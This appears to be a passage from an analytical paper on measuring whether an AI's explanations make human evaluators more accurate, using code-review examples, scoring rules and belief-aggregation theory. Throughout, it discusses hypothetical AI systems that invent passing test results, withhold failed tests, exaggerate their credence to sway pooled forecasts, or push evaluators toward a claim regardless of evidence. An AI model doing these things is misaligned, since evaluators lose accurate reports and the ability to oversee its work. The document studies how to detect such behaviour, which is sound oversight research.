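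As with an AI's track record, the remedy is to choose at random which cases to investigate, including some that nobody suspects. The chances don't have to be equal, as long as the team knows them. If it investigates every change to the payment system and one in ten of the other changes, it can count each of the others it investigates ten times in the average. This corrects the bias, but the average is noisier than if the same number of cases had been chosen with equal chances, so the team needs more than the 256 in the example.

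An AI's influence can determine which claims resolve. If the AI lowers the evaluator's probability for a code change from 0.60 to 0.30, the team will probably reject the change and never find out whether it was sound. The team's data would therefore not show when an AI had wrongly talked people out of merging a colleague's good code. To catch this, the team would have to investigate some of the changes it rejected.

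The AI may also affect how a claim resolves. It can make a claim so vague that almost any outcome would fit it, or write the tests that decide whether its own code works. Wen and colleagues describe programs that passed every test the evaluators had written but were still partly wrong. A prediction can also help cause the outcome it describes. If an AI persuades a manager that a project will finish by Friday, and the manager therefore assigns more people to it, the manager's new credence may prove accurate even though the AI had no good reason for its prediction.

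The answer key is often somebody's judgment. For their reading questions, Wen and colleagues took as correct whatever answer three to five people had decided on without a time limit. They counted a program as correct if it passed a set of tests, 34 on average, which could still miss a bug. Rahman and colleagues relied on experts' reading of the scientific literature. Carro and colleagues wrote their statements themselves, and no experts in the relevant fields checked them.

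A small error rate in the key can matter when the gain is small. If 80 percent of code changes are sound but the key is wrong about one change in ten, at random, then 74 percent will appear sound, and the measured gain will be −0.006 instead of +0.03. A developer who knows the error rate can correct for it, since (0.74 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.80. But this correction works only if the key's mistakes are unrelated to the truth and to the AI's influence. An expert who reads the AI's explanation before deciding on the answer may make the same mistake as the evaluator, and the developer would then record their shared error as a gain.

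## Should an influence be judged by what was expected or by what happened?

Honest evidence sometimes makes an evaluator less accurate through bad luck. Suppose the evaluator has a credence of 0.50 that a code change is sound, and the AI reports the result of a test that is right 80 percent of the time. A pass raises the credence to 0.80 and a fail lowers it to 0.20. In four cases out of five, the test is right, the Brier penalty falls from 0.25 to 0.04, and the accuracy gain is +0.21. In the fifth, the test is wrong, the penalty rises to 0.64, and the gain is −0.39. The average gain is 0.8 × 0.21 − 0.2 × 0.39 = +0.09.

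Whether the report was a good influence in the fifth case depends on when one judges it. An ex ante judgment uses only what people knew before the test, while an ex post judgment also uses the outcome. Mongin and Pivato (2018) draw the same distinction in welfare economics, between people's preferences before and after they learn how things turned out. The AI often sees the evidence first, which adds an interim stage when the AI knows the test result but nobody knows whether the code is sound.

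Manipulation can also make an evaluator more accurate by luck. Suppose an AI thinks it has found a serious flaw in some code, so its credence that the code is sound is 0.20. It wants the code merged anyway, so it makes up a passing test result, and the evaluator's credence rises from 0.50 to 0.80. But the AI was wrong about the flaw and the code is sound, so the lie has moved the evaluator closer to the truth.

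| Influence | Ex ante gain | Interim gain | Ex post gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| An honest test fails, though the code is sound | +0.09 | +0.09 | −0.39 |
| The AI invents a pass for code it wrongly thinks is flawed | −0.09 | −0.27 | +0.21 |

The ex ante figures use the evaluator's initial probability of 0.50, and the ex ante figure for the invented pass also assumes that the AI claims a pass for every change. The interim figures use the AI's credence, which is 0.20 in both rows if the honest AI also started at 0.50. The honest AI looks better on both measures before the outcome is known, but the dishonest AI did better by 0.60 when judged by the outcome.

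When everyone agrees on the probabilities and they are correct, the ex ante and ex post views agree over many cases, because a policy with an expected gain of +0.09 will also average about +0.09. The two views are harder to reconcile when people disagree about the probabilities. According to Mongin and Pivato, one can accept both an ex ante and an ex post standard of social welfare under risk, but not under uncertainty, where people have to rely on their own probabilities. Summarising a 1981 paper on the same conflict in *Abstracts of Articles and Research Papers*, the economist Peter Hammond writes that if society's probabilities differ from individuals' own, a social welfare function based on them won't respect the trades that individuals want to make on uncertain events.

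Suppose two reviewers with credences of 0.90 and 0.30 in a code change bet $10 against each other on it at even odds. One expects to win $8 and the other expects to win $4, so both want the bet, although whatever one wins the other loses. Someone who cares about how both end up and uses a single probability for both may well want to stop them. An AI and an evaluator can likewise agree beforehand to an influence that does harm. If both believe that a worthless test is 80 percent accurate, both expect a gain of 0.09 from it. Because the test is worthless, the evaluator will actually move to 0.80 or 0.20 at random, for an average gain of −0.09.

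### Judging a decision by its result

A case from the philosopher Frank Jackson shows why an ex post standard is a poor guide to action. As Feldman retells it, Dr. Jill has three treatments for her patient John. In Jackson's version, one drug will relieve the disease without curing it. Of the other two, one will cure John and the other will kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which. She ought to give him the first drug, even though she knows that one of the others would have a better result.

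An evaluator with no evidence about a claim is in a similar position. Staying at 0.50 gains nothing. Moving to one of 0.80 or 0.20 is certain to gain 0.21, but the evaluator can't tell which, and choosing between them by tossing a coin has an expected gain of −0.09. So the evaluator should stay at 0.50, even though one of the other two will turn out to be more accurate.

Jackson prefers expected value because when we act "we must perforce use what is available to us at the time" (quoted in Heydari Fard 2018, *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem*). Feldman doubts that this answers the charge that utilitarianism is impractical.

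People find it hard to ignore outcomes even when they know everything the decision maker knew. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, described a man who could take $200 or an 80 percent chance of $300. They told participants that a fair roulette wheel would settle the gamble and that the man had no further information. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision to gamble 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They rated his decision to take the $200 at 15.1 on average when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won.

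In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, 20 students rated a physician's decision to go ahead with a heart operation that kills 8 percent of patients. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating was 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died. In a later experiment, Baron and Hershey used only the ratings of people who had said that the outcome shouldn't matter, and still found a bias. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the first experiment with 692 people and again found that outcomes influenced the ratings.

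An evaluator with the same bias would lose trust in an honest AI whenever its test misled them, which would happen in one case out of five. But Baron and Hershey think outcomes are sometimes relevant. The main legitimate reason to consider them, which their experiments removed, is that a bad result may be evidence of what the decision maker knew. They add that outcomes are especially useful when decision makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators. An AI whose reward depends on approval has such a motive, and its evaluator usually can't see what it knew.

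### Two AIs with the same average gain

Judging many cases together removes most of the luck, but it doesn't always separate honest influence from manipulation. Suppose a second AI runs no tests and persuades the evaluator to raise its probability that a code change is sound from 0.50 to 0.80 every time. If 80 percent of the changes are sound, the accuracy gain is +0.21 for each of those and −0.39 for each of the rest. These gains have the same distribution as the honest tester's, and so the same average of +0.09. A developer who records only accuracy gains therefore couldn't tell the two AIs apart, even with a million cases.

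Calibration would even favour the AI that has no evidence. That AI leaves the evaluator with a credence of 0.80 in every change, and 80 percent of the changes are sound. With the honest test, the evaluator's credence is 0.80 in the changes that pass, of which 94 percent are sound, and 0.20 in those that fail, of which half are sound. The evaluator responded correctly to the test but started from a credence that was too low for this set of changes.

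Dorst (2023), in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, argues more generally that miscalibration can be a poor sign of irrationality. In one example, someone will draw a coin from an urn of 60 double-headed and 40 double-tailed coins and toss it ten times. You should be 60 percent confident that each toss will land heads, but you already know that either all ten will or none will.

Evidence about code can have the same structure. Suppose an AI checks 100 changes with one testing tool, which has an 80 percent chance of working perfectly and a 20 percent chance of having its labels reversed. Each result is 80 percent reliable, so the expected gain is +0.09 per change. But the actual average gain over the 100 changes will be either +0.21 or −0.39. An honest AI could do badly across a whole project because its tool happened to have reversed labels.

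Choosing cases by how they turned out creates another distortion. Dorst simulated a forecaster who knew the exact bias of every coin. In the trials where only 60 percent of the forecaster's guesses were right, their average confidence was 72.7 percent, which looks like overconfidence but was partly bad luck. In a study of 200 Americans who compared the populations of cities, Dorst separated the questions that people mostly got wrong. Participants were 75 percent confident on those and right 45 percent of the time. The simulation suggests that even perfectly rational people would show part of that gap.

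A developer who investigates only the projects with the worst results will have the same problem. If an AI honestly tests ten changes in each of 100 projects, with independent errors, about 12 projects will have at least four misleading results. The average gain in each of those projects will be −0.03 or worse, although the AI behaved the same way in all 100.

### Changing the mix of claims

The honest tester and the AI that pushes every claim differ in how much their results depend on the share of claims that are true.

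| Share of changes that are sound | Honest 80% test | Pushing every claim to 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.09 | +0.15 |
| 80% | +0.09 | +0.09 |
| 65% | +0.09 | 0 |
| 50% | +0.09 | −0.09 |
| 20% | +0.09 | −0.27 |

A developer can use this by planting flaws in sound code until half of the changes are flawed. If the evaluator still starts at 0.50, the gain from the honest test stays at +0.09, while the gain from pushing every claim falls to −0.09.

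A developer who knows which changes were sound can do part of this calculation with the original data. Pushing every claim gains 0.21 on each sound change and loses 0.39 on each flawed one, which averages −0.09 when the two groups have equal weight. The honest test averages +0.09 in each group. Unlike reweighting old cases, planting new flaws also checks whether the AI behaves the same way when flaws are more common or of a different kind.

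Failing on the new mix doesn't prove that an AI was dishonest. It may have told the evaluator truthfully that 80 percent of the team's changes are sound. That was useful for the team's ordinary work, but it becomes false once someone plants more flaws. The test shows only that the influence came from a general rate rather than anything about the particular change. Such an influence doesn't help the team decide which changes to merge. An AI could also pass dishonestly, by recognizing planted flaws and being careful only about those.

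### When the AI knows that true evidence will mislead

In the examples so far, an honest AI didn't know that its evidence would mislead. Now suppose the code has failed the 80 percent accurate test, and the AI has traced the failure to a mistake in the test. The AI is now 99 percent sure that the code is sound, but its analysis is too long for the evaluator to follow. If the AI reports the failure, the evaluator's probability that the code is sound will fall from 0.50 to 0.20, for an expected gain of −0.38 by the AI's probability. If it says nothing, the gain is zero.

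The AI's argument for silence is strong. If the purpose is to make the evaluator more accurate, it seems perverse to show them a failure that the AI has good reason to think will make them less accurate. The evaluator wouldn't rely on the failure either if they understood what the AI had found. Silence can help even when the AI isn't nearly certain that the code is sound. The midpoint between 0.50 and 0.20 is 0.35, so reporting a failure reduces accuracy on average whenever the code has more than a 35 percent chance of being sound.

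But before the test, the evaluator didn't know whether the AI would be right about which results were misleading. By Good's theorem, an evaluator who can use the evidence properly should therefore want the AI to report every result and say whether it thinks the result is misleading.

The next table compares three policies when half of the changes are sound. The AI always reports passes and recognizes every misleading failure, but it dismisses some correct failures as misleading. Under the silent policy, the evaluator doesn't know about the hidden failures and stays at 0.50. Under the policy of reporting with an opinion, the evaluator knows how often the AI dismisses correct failures.

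| Share of correct failures the AI wrongly dismisses | Report every result without comment | Stay silent about failures it thinks misleading | Report every result with the AI's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +0.090 | +0.129 | +0.170 |
| 25% | +0.090 | +0.108 | +0.120 |
| 50% | +0.090 | +0.087 | +0.103 |
| 75% | +0.090 | +0.066 | +0.095 |
| 100% | +0.090 | +0.045 | +0.090 |

Staying silent works better than reporting a failure without comment if the AI wrongly dismisses fewer than about 46 percent of the correct failures. So an AI with good judgment can help an unsuspecting evaluator by hiding results. But in every row, the evaluator does even better if the AI reports the failure and gives its opinion. With a 25 percent error rate, for example, a failure that the AI calls misleading leaves a well-informed evaluator's credence at 0.50, which is the credence the AI was supposed to protect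 by hiding the failure. The evaluator can also be certain that the code is flawed when the AI doesn't dispute a failure.

The case for silence is strongest when the evaluator can't properly use the AI's opinion. If they treat every comment as an excuse and move to 0.20 regardless, reporting everything gains only 0.09, while an AI with perfect judgment could gain 0.129 by staying quiet. A rule of full disclosure therefore reduces the accuracy gain when the AI is reliable but the evaluator doesn't trust it.

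One objection is that evaluators who never see the hidden failures cannot know which row of the table applies to them. An AI that has wrongly convinced itself that a test is broken will feel as entitled to withhold the result as one that is right, and an AI that wants approval has a motive to convince itself. Once evaluators know that the AI ran a test and hides every failure, they should treat silence as a failure and move to 0.20 anyway. Disclosure at least leaves a record that someone with more time can check.

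The AI can also report the failure and then look for better evidence. If it is right about the code, a different test with the same accuracy has an 80 percent chance of passing. One pass would raise the evaluator's probability from 0.20 back to 0.50, and a second would raise it to 0.80. The AI has to report failures from these tests too, since otherwise it would be running tests until it got the answer it wanted.

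### Blame, reward and policy

Someone deciding whether to blame an AI for an influence should ask what it knew and what it was trying to do. By that standard, the AI that made up a passing test result did wrong even though the code was sound, and the AI whose honest test misled the evaluator did nothing wrong. But the AI's own credence doesn't always settle whether it is to blame. Jackson's theory, as Heydari Fard describes it, uses the beliefs people actually have, not the ones they ought to have. Heydari Fard objects that a decision can be rational by this standard and still blameworthy. An AI might be blameworthy in this way if it was sincerely confident in code that it could easily have checked but didn't.

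An AI's knowledge is hard to observe, so outcomes can help people decide whether to blame it. Suppose a developer thinks an AI is equally likely to be the honest tester or the AI that pushes every claim to 0.80. If half of the claims are true, the chance of a loss is 20 percent with the honest tester and 50 percent with the other AI. One loss raises the probability that the AI is pushing every claim from 50 to 71 percent, which is a reason to investigate but not proof. If 80 percent of the claims are true, the chance of a loss is 20 percent with either AI, so the developer learns nothing from a loss.

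In training, it can make sense to reward an influence for how it turned out. An honest AI will sometimes receive a penalty it doesn't deserve, but over many cases good and bad luck mostly cancel out. A training reward is meant to encourage useful behaviour, and it can do that even if it is unfair in a particular case. The mix of true and false claims also matters. If 80 percent are true, an AI earns as much by pushing every claim to 0.80 as by running the test and letting the evaluator respond from 0.50, so if testing takes even a little extra effort, pushing becomes the better option. An AI could earn more, about 0.13, by running the test and also persuading the evaluator to allow for the high share of true claims. If half the claims are true and half are false, testing earns clearly more than pushing.

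Even on a balanced mix, rewarding realised gains can give an AI the same reason to hide evidence from an unsuspecting evaluator as the adviser has in Che and Kartik's model. If a test fails but the AI's other evidence leaves its credence that the code is sound at 0.40, the AI thinks the code is probably flawed. Yet it expects a reward of −0.03 for reporting the failure and zero for keeping quiet. A developer who wants the evaluator to see that failure has to require disclosure separately and penalise the AI for omitting results, whatever effect they would have had on accuracy.

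A policy for future cases should be judged by its expected results, but past outcomes should inform the probabilities used. Baron and Hershey illustrate this with a game in which drawing a red card wins $20, from either an ordinary deck or one with an unknown share of red cards. Drawing a black card from the ordinary deck and putting it back doesn't change the odds of the next draw, but drawing one from the unknown deck is a reason to switch. In their experiment, another student drew from the unknown deck and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching was the better decision after a loss, but 12 of 29 participants became less willing to let that student choose for them after seeing the student lose twice, compared with 1 of 29 after seeing two wins.

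The same reasoning applies to a test of code. If long experience has established that the test is 80 percent accurate, one misleading result is no reason to stop using it. But suppose the team thinks the test is equally likely to be 80 or 60 percent accurate, and evaluators always respond as though it were 80 percent. The expected gain is +0.03 at first, +0.01 after one misleading result, and −0.006 after two. At that point, evaluators should respond less strongly to the test, but they don't have to ignore it. Even a 60 percent accurate test has an expected gain of +0.01 for an evaluator who starts at 0.50 and moves only to 0.60 or 0.40.

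## Can a rule avoid choosing one party's probabilities?

A developer who doesn't want to pick one party's probabilities could approve an influence only if it has a positive expected accuracy gain under all of them. In the code example, the evaluator starts at 0.60, the reference forecaster is at 0.70 and the AI is at 0.95. Across that range, the expected gain from moving the evaluator to 0.90 runs from −0.09 to +0.12, so the parties disagree about whether the move would improve accuracy. Because the gain is linear in the probability, the developer only has to check the two ends of the range, and consulting more people with probabilities in between would not change the result.

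The developer still has to decide what to do when the parties disagree. Blocking the explanation gives up an average gain of 0.03 if 80 percent of such changes are sound, and 0.12 if 95 percent are. Allowing every influence that at least one party approves of is far too lenient, since the AI, whose probability is 0.95, would approve of moving the evaluator from 0.60 to complete certainty.

### Losses under every belief

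Economists have studied unanimity rules of this kind for bets and trades. *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) begins with two men who disagree about whether a pillow's filling is natural. Joe thinks the chance is 90 percent, and Bob thinks it is 10 percent. They bet $100 and must cut the pillow open to find out, so the winner has to spend $50 on a new one. Each expects to make $35. But the $100 only passes from one to the other, so together they lose $50 whatever the filling is.

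Brunnermeier and colleagues call an outcome belief-neutral inefficient if it is inefficient under every reasonable belief, and they count every weighted average of the parties' beliefs as reasonable. They designed the criterion for a planner who knows that some people's beliefs are distorted but can't tell whose.

An AI can cause the same kind of loss by telling different evaluators different things. Suppose two evaluators both have a credence of 0.50 that some code is sound, and the AI moves one to 0.80 and the other to 0.20. By their new credences, each expects to have gained 0.09 in accuracy. But one has gained 0.21 and the other has lost 0.39, so their total accuracy has fallen by 0.18 whether or not the code is sound. In general, a group's average Brier penalty is the squared distance between its average credence and the truth, plus the variance of its members' credences. An AI that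 increases the variance of evaluators' credences without changing the average therefore always makes them less accurate overall.

With only one evaluator and one claim, nothing cancels in this way. Brunnermeier and colleagues accept that their criterion can't be used to assess one person's mistake in isolation, such as putting most of one's savings into a single company. It can also leave a bet unclassified. If Bob thinks the pillow is probably poisonous, and removing it would be worth $100 to the public, the bet does good by his beliefs and harm by Joe's. They advise the planner not to intervene in such cases. In a market, that means letting people trade, but for an AI whose explanations need approval, it is unclear whether it means allowing the explanation or withholding approval.

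The developer also has to choose the range of credences. If the parties' credences are 0.80, 0.85 and 0.95, they all approve of moving the evaluator from 0.60 to 0.90, but the average gain is −0.03 if only 70 percent of such changes are sound. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) notes that a decision maker may reasonably reject a unanimous opinion if she doubts the whole panel's expertise. Widening the range protects against shared mistakes but also blocks more explanations that would have helped.

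### Agreement for conflicting reasons

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) proposes a more permissive condition. Everyone in a trade must prefer it by their own beliefs, and there must also be some single belief under which they would all prefer it. A bet on the price of oil between two people who care only about their expected winnings fails, because no single probability makes both sides expect to win. A deal between an inventor who gives her start-up a 90 percent chance of success and an investor who gives it 30 percent can pass. She doesn't want to risk her own money and he can afford to risk his, so both would want the deal even if he shared her belief.

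This condition adds nothing when all the parties care only about the evaluator's accuracy and each expects a gain, because any one of their credences already serves as the single belief. On its own, it would not rule out any fixed move, since the move always has an expected gain in accuracy under the evaluator's new credence. It does rule out the AI's influence on the two evaluators it drove apart, if each cares only about their own accuracy. No single probability that the code is sound gives both an expected gain, since the first gains only if it is above 0.65 and the second only if it is below 0.35.

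*Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2014) proposes a stricter rule, which requires everyone to prefer the change under each party's beliefs. For a single evaluator's accuracy, this is the same as checking the expected gain under each party's beliefs.

These proposals respond to a problem that Mongin (2015) illustrates in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* with a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a fast-growing neighbour. Some of the poor country's people want to modernise and think the bridge will end the old way of life. The rest want to keep that way of life and think the bridge will only add a little convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin argues that this agreement should carry no weight because the two groups' reasons contradict each other.

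The same can happen when everyone wants the evaluator to be accurate. Suppose a team considers showing the output of a new testing tool to an evaluator whose probability is 0.50. One engineer is sure that the tool is 80 percent accurate and that the evaluator will read it correctly. Another is sure that the tool's labels are reversed and that the evaluator will correct for this. Both expect a gain of 0.09. But if the first engineer is right about the tool and the second is right about the evaluator, the gain is −0.27. Any average of the two engineers' overall beliefs still gives 0.09, so averaging doesn't reveal the danger. To see it, the developer has to combine one engineer's view of the tool with the other's view of the evaluator.

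People can also have conflicting reasons for agreeing on whose probabilities to use. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment both accept a two-thirds voting rule because each group thinks that more than two thirds of voters agree with it. Similarly, an AI's developer and an outside auditor might agree to use a reference forecaster because one expects it to give a probability of 0.95 and the other expects 0.60, in which case their agreement is not evidence that the forecaster is good.

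### Judging policies instead of single moves

Every fixed move lowers expected accuracy when calculated with the evaluator's old credence, so no fixed move can win unanimous approval if the range includes that credence. The developer could leave it out, but would then be deciding that the evaluator's doubts don't count. With a range from 0.70 to 0.95, for example, every upward move from 0.60 to a credence below 0.80 would pass.

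A better solution is to keep the evaluator's credence and apply the rule to policies. The honest 80 percent accurate test passes, since all the parties expect it to help the evaluator at 0.60. A policy of giving explanations can also pass. Suppose the AI produces a convincing explanation for 90 percent of sound changes and 30 percent of flawed ones, and the evaluator moves to 0.90 when convinced and otherwise stays at 0.60. If a share p of the changes is sound, the average gain is

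0.90 × 0.15p − 0.30 × 0.45(1 − p) = 0.27p − 0.135.

This is +0.027 at 0.60 and +0.12 at 0.95, so all the parties approve of the policy even though they disagree about the particular move.

The parties must still agree on how often the AI is convincing, even if they disagree about the code. If a sceptic at 0.60 thinks the AI can convincingly defend 50 percent of flawed changes, the sceptic expects a gain of −0.009 and unanimity fails. Needing agreement only about the AI is still progress, because a developer can estimate how often it is convincing by testing it on code with known flaws. Some honest tests will also fail under the Brier rule, because a nearly certain AI can object to them.

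### Pooling the parties' credences

Pooling always gives a verdict because the developer combines the parties' credences into one probability. A linear pool is the weighted average of the credences. A logarithmic pool averages the logarithm of each party's odds, p/(1 − p), and converts the result back into a probability.

Someone has to choose the weights. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) describes an expert's weight as how much the person combining the forecasts trusts that expert. If a linear pool combines the evaluator's probability of 0.60 with the AI's 0.95, the explanation passes when the AI's weight is more than three sevenths, about 43 percent. A developer who chooses equal weights therefore approves the explanation, though by only 0.015.

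If the forecaster at 0.70 joins them with equal weight, the linear pool is exactly 0.75, and the expected gain is zero. The logarithmic pool is 0.80, and the gain is +0.03. The table shows what happens if the AI exaggerates its credence while the others report honestly.

| The AI's report | Linear pool | Expected gain | Logarithmic pool | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.750 | 0 | 0.802 | +0.031 |
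| 0.99 | 0.763 | +0.008 | 0.875 | +0.075 |
| 0.999 | 0.766 | +0.010 | 0.938 | +0.113 |
| 1 | 0.767 | +0.010 | 1 | +0.150 |

With the linear pool, exaggeration can add at most 0.010 to the gain. With the logarithmic pool, an AI that claims certainty overrides the other parties, unless one of them is certain of the opposite.

The logarithmic pool's sensitivity can also be useful. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives an example in which one forecaster says 0.001 and another says 0.5. The logarithmic pool is about 0.03, while the linear pool, which is the average, is about 0.25. If the forecaster at 0.001 has found a fatal flaw, the lower figure is much better. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) lists the lack of a veto for individual parties as a disadvantage of the linear pool. But if a developer gives every party a veto,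 a party that is wrong or lying can use it too.

The other parties may exaggerate too. In *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi, 2024), people who know each other's beliefs report probabilities, and the group invests its money according to the average. Under the paper's main assumptions, each person's payoff is the expected logarithmic score of that average, calculated from their own belief, so everyone wants the average to match it. If the AI and the evaluator played this game, the AI would report 1, the evaluator would report 0.20 to compensate, and neither could do better by changing their report. The average would be 0.60, the evaluator's real credence, and the explanation would fail. If only the AI exaggerated, the average would be 0.80 and the explanation would pass.

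With three players, the AI and the forecaster would report 1 and the evaluator would report 0. The pooled report would be 0.667, and the expected gain would be −0.05. Chambers and colleagues show more generally that this game tends to produce polarized reports, whatever people really believe.

Even when the parties report honestly, pooling can give a badly wrong probability if they hold different information. Mongin shows this with balls drawn from an urn, and a similar example works for code. Suppose a program works only if its two components use the same date format. Each component independently has a 10 percent chance of using a rare format instead of the common one. Two reviewers each inspect one component, and both find the rare format. Each thinks the program has a 10 percent chance of working, so either pool gives 0.10. But the program is certain to work, because the formats match.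 An AI that explained this and moved the evaluator from 0.10 to 1 would have an expected gain of −0.81 under the pooled credence, when the real gain is +0.81. A unanimity rule would also block the explanation.

Mongin points out that the problem disappears if the two people hear each other's answers, because each can then work out what the other saw. The type of pool sometimes matters. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) discusses a related example with three horses, in which the logarithmic pool correctly identifies the winner. Similarly, if one of three components contains a bug and two reviewers have each cleared a different one, the logarithmic pool assigns a probability of 100 percent to the bug being in the third, while the linear pool assigns 50 percent.

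Pooling can also overrule a unanimous verdict when people care about different mistakes. Suppose one reviewer is responsible for a payment system, where the team should merge a change only if its credence exceeds 0.88, and another for a minor tool with a cut-off of 0.65. The first has a credence of 0.90 in the change and the second has 0.66, so each approves of an explanation that would lead the team to merge it. At their average of 0.78, merging the change is a mistake for the payment system but still right for the minor tool. If the payment system counts twice as much, pooling then counts against the explanation, though both reviewers approved of it. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) reviews theorems showing that when people disagree in their beliefs, a group that maximizes expected utility and always respects unanimous preferences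 must give some individual dictatorial power.

### Preparing for the worst case

A worst-case rule ranks influences by the lowest expected gain they have under any probability in the range. When the only choice is whether to give the explanation, this rule gives the same answer as a unanimity rule, which blocks any influence that fails under at least one of those probabilities. Unlike the unanimity rule, it can also rank several influences that all pass or all fail.

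The lowest expected gain always lies at one end of the range, at the most sceptical party's credence for an upward move and the most confident party's for a downward move. The developer therefore still uses one person's probabilities, and the direction of the move determines whose. *Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025) contains a related result in welfare economics. Under certain conditions, a planner who wants decisions that are robust to the possibility that everyone's beliefs are wrong adopts a single individual's belief and never a mixture.

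The answer also depends on which worst case the developer wants to avoid. The developer could compare the largest regrets instead of the lowest gains, where regret is the extra expected penalty for not having the right credence. If the right credence may be anything from 0.60 to 0.95, an evaluator who stays at 0.60 risks a regret of 0.35² = 0.1225, while one whom the explanation moves to 0.90 risks 0.30² = 0.09, so giving the explanation is safer by this standard. Moving to 0.775 would be safer still, with a largest regret of about 0.03. Minimizing the largest regret rejects fewer useful explanations than maximizing the lowest gain, but it accepts some that are expected to reduce accuracy under the evaluator's initial credence.

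Another way to set the range is to start from one distribution and include every distribution close to it. Libgober (2026), in *Disagreeing About What the Buyer Might Learn*, does this for a buyer who decides what to find out about a product before the seller sets a price. The seller knows which sources the buyer consulted but may have a different view of what she probably learned from them. The buyer prepares for the seller belief that would be worst for her, among those within a fixed relative entropy of her own.

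In the code example, a reference forecaster at 0.85 expects a gain of +0.06. If the developer allows for every probability within a relative entropy of 0.01 of that forecast, the lowest is about 0.80, and the explanation passes with an expected gain of roughly +0.03. If the limit is 0.05, the lowest is about 0.73, and the explanation fails with an expected gain of −0.01. The verdict changes at a limit of about 0.034. The method doesn't determine the right limit, so the developer has to choose it, as well as the reference forecaster.

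Libgober also shows why a little caution can help. If the buyer ignores possible disagreement, the best plan makes the seller indifferent between several prices. An arbitrarily small difference in beliefs can then lead the seller to choose the highest price, which leaves the buyer with no gain. An AI that pushes an evaluator as far as a forecaster's probability allows creates a similar risk. If the forecaster's probability is 0.70, moving the evaluator from 0.60 to 0.79 has an expected gain of +0.002. If the right probability is 0.69, the same move has an expected gain of −0.002.

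Evidence can narrow the range. Suppose the developer thinks the share of changes that are sound is 60, 70, 80 or 90 percent, each equally likely at first. After people check 100 typical changes and find 85 sound, the 70 percent hypothesis has a probability of only about 0.3 percent, and the 60 percent hypothesis almost zero. If the developer ignores hypotheses with a probability below 1 percent, the worst case is 80 percent and the developer approves the explanation. If the cut-off is 0.1 percent, the worst case is still 70 percent and the developer rejects it. More data would eventually make both cut-offs give the same result, but the rule still depends on the developer's probabilities through the choice of hypotheses, their initial weights and the cut-off.

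### Ranking evidence by how informative it is

A developer could also judge the evidence only by how informative it is, regardless of where it will move the evaluator. The statistician David Blackwell showed how to compare some tests without using anyone's opinion of the claim. One test is more informative than another if adding random noise to its results reproduces the other, which is the same condition as in the theorem by Kartik and colleagues. For example, flipping a random quarter of an 80 percent accurate test's results makes it 65 percent accurate, so the original test is more informative than the 65 percent accurate one. Blackwell proved that this condition holds exactly when everyone who interprets the results correctly expects to decide at least as well with the more informative test, whatever their prior probabilities and goals.

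This is a clear reason to object to selective reporting. If an AI runs ten tests and shows only a pass, anyone with all ten results could work out what the AI would have shown. The full record is therefore at least as informative as the selected result, and the developer can require it without taking a view on the code. The same argument favours reporting a failed test with the AI's opinion over reporting the test alone.

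But the ordering gives no credit for many useful explanations. If the evaluator already has the code, an argument based only on that code adds nothing for an ideal reasoner, who would have worked it out unaided, even though a real evaluator might have needed a week to do so. A short summary is never more informative than the logs it summarises, so an AI rewarded by this standard could do well by handing over ten thousand pages of logs.

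The ordering also ignores how the evaluator interprets the evidence. A test with secretly reversed labels is exactly as informative as the original, because anyone who knew about the reversal could undo it, but it will mislead an evaluator who doesn't know. To exclude such cases, the developer has to find out what the evaluator believes about the test.

Many tests can't be ranked without choosing someone's probabilities. Suppose one test passes all sound code and half of the flawed code, while another fails all flawed code and half of the sound code. Adding noise to either test's results can't reproduce the other's. An evaluator who thinks the code has a 0.60 probability of being sound expects a Brier gain of 0.09 from the first test and 0.07 from the second. An evaluator who puts that probability at 0.40 expects 0.07 from the first and 0.09 from the second. A team with time for only one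 test therefore has to decide whose probability to use.
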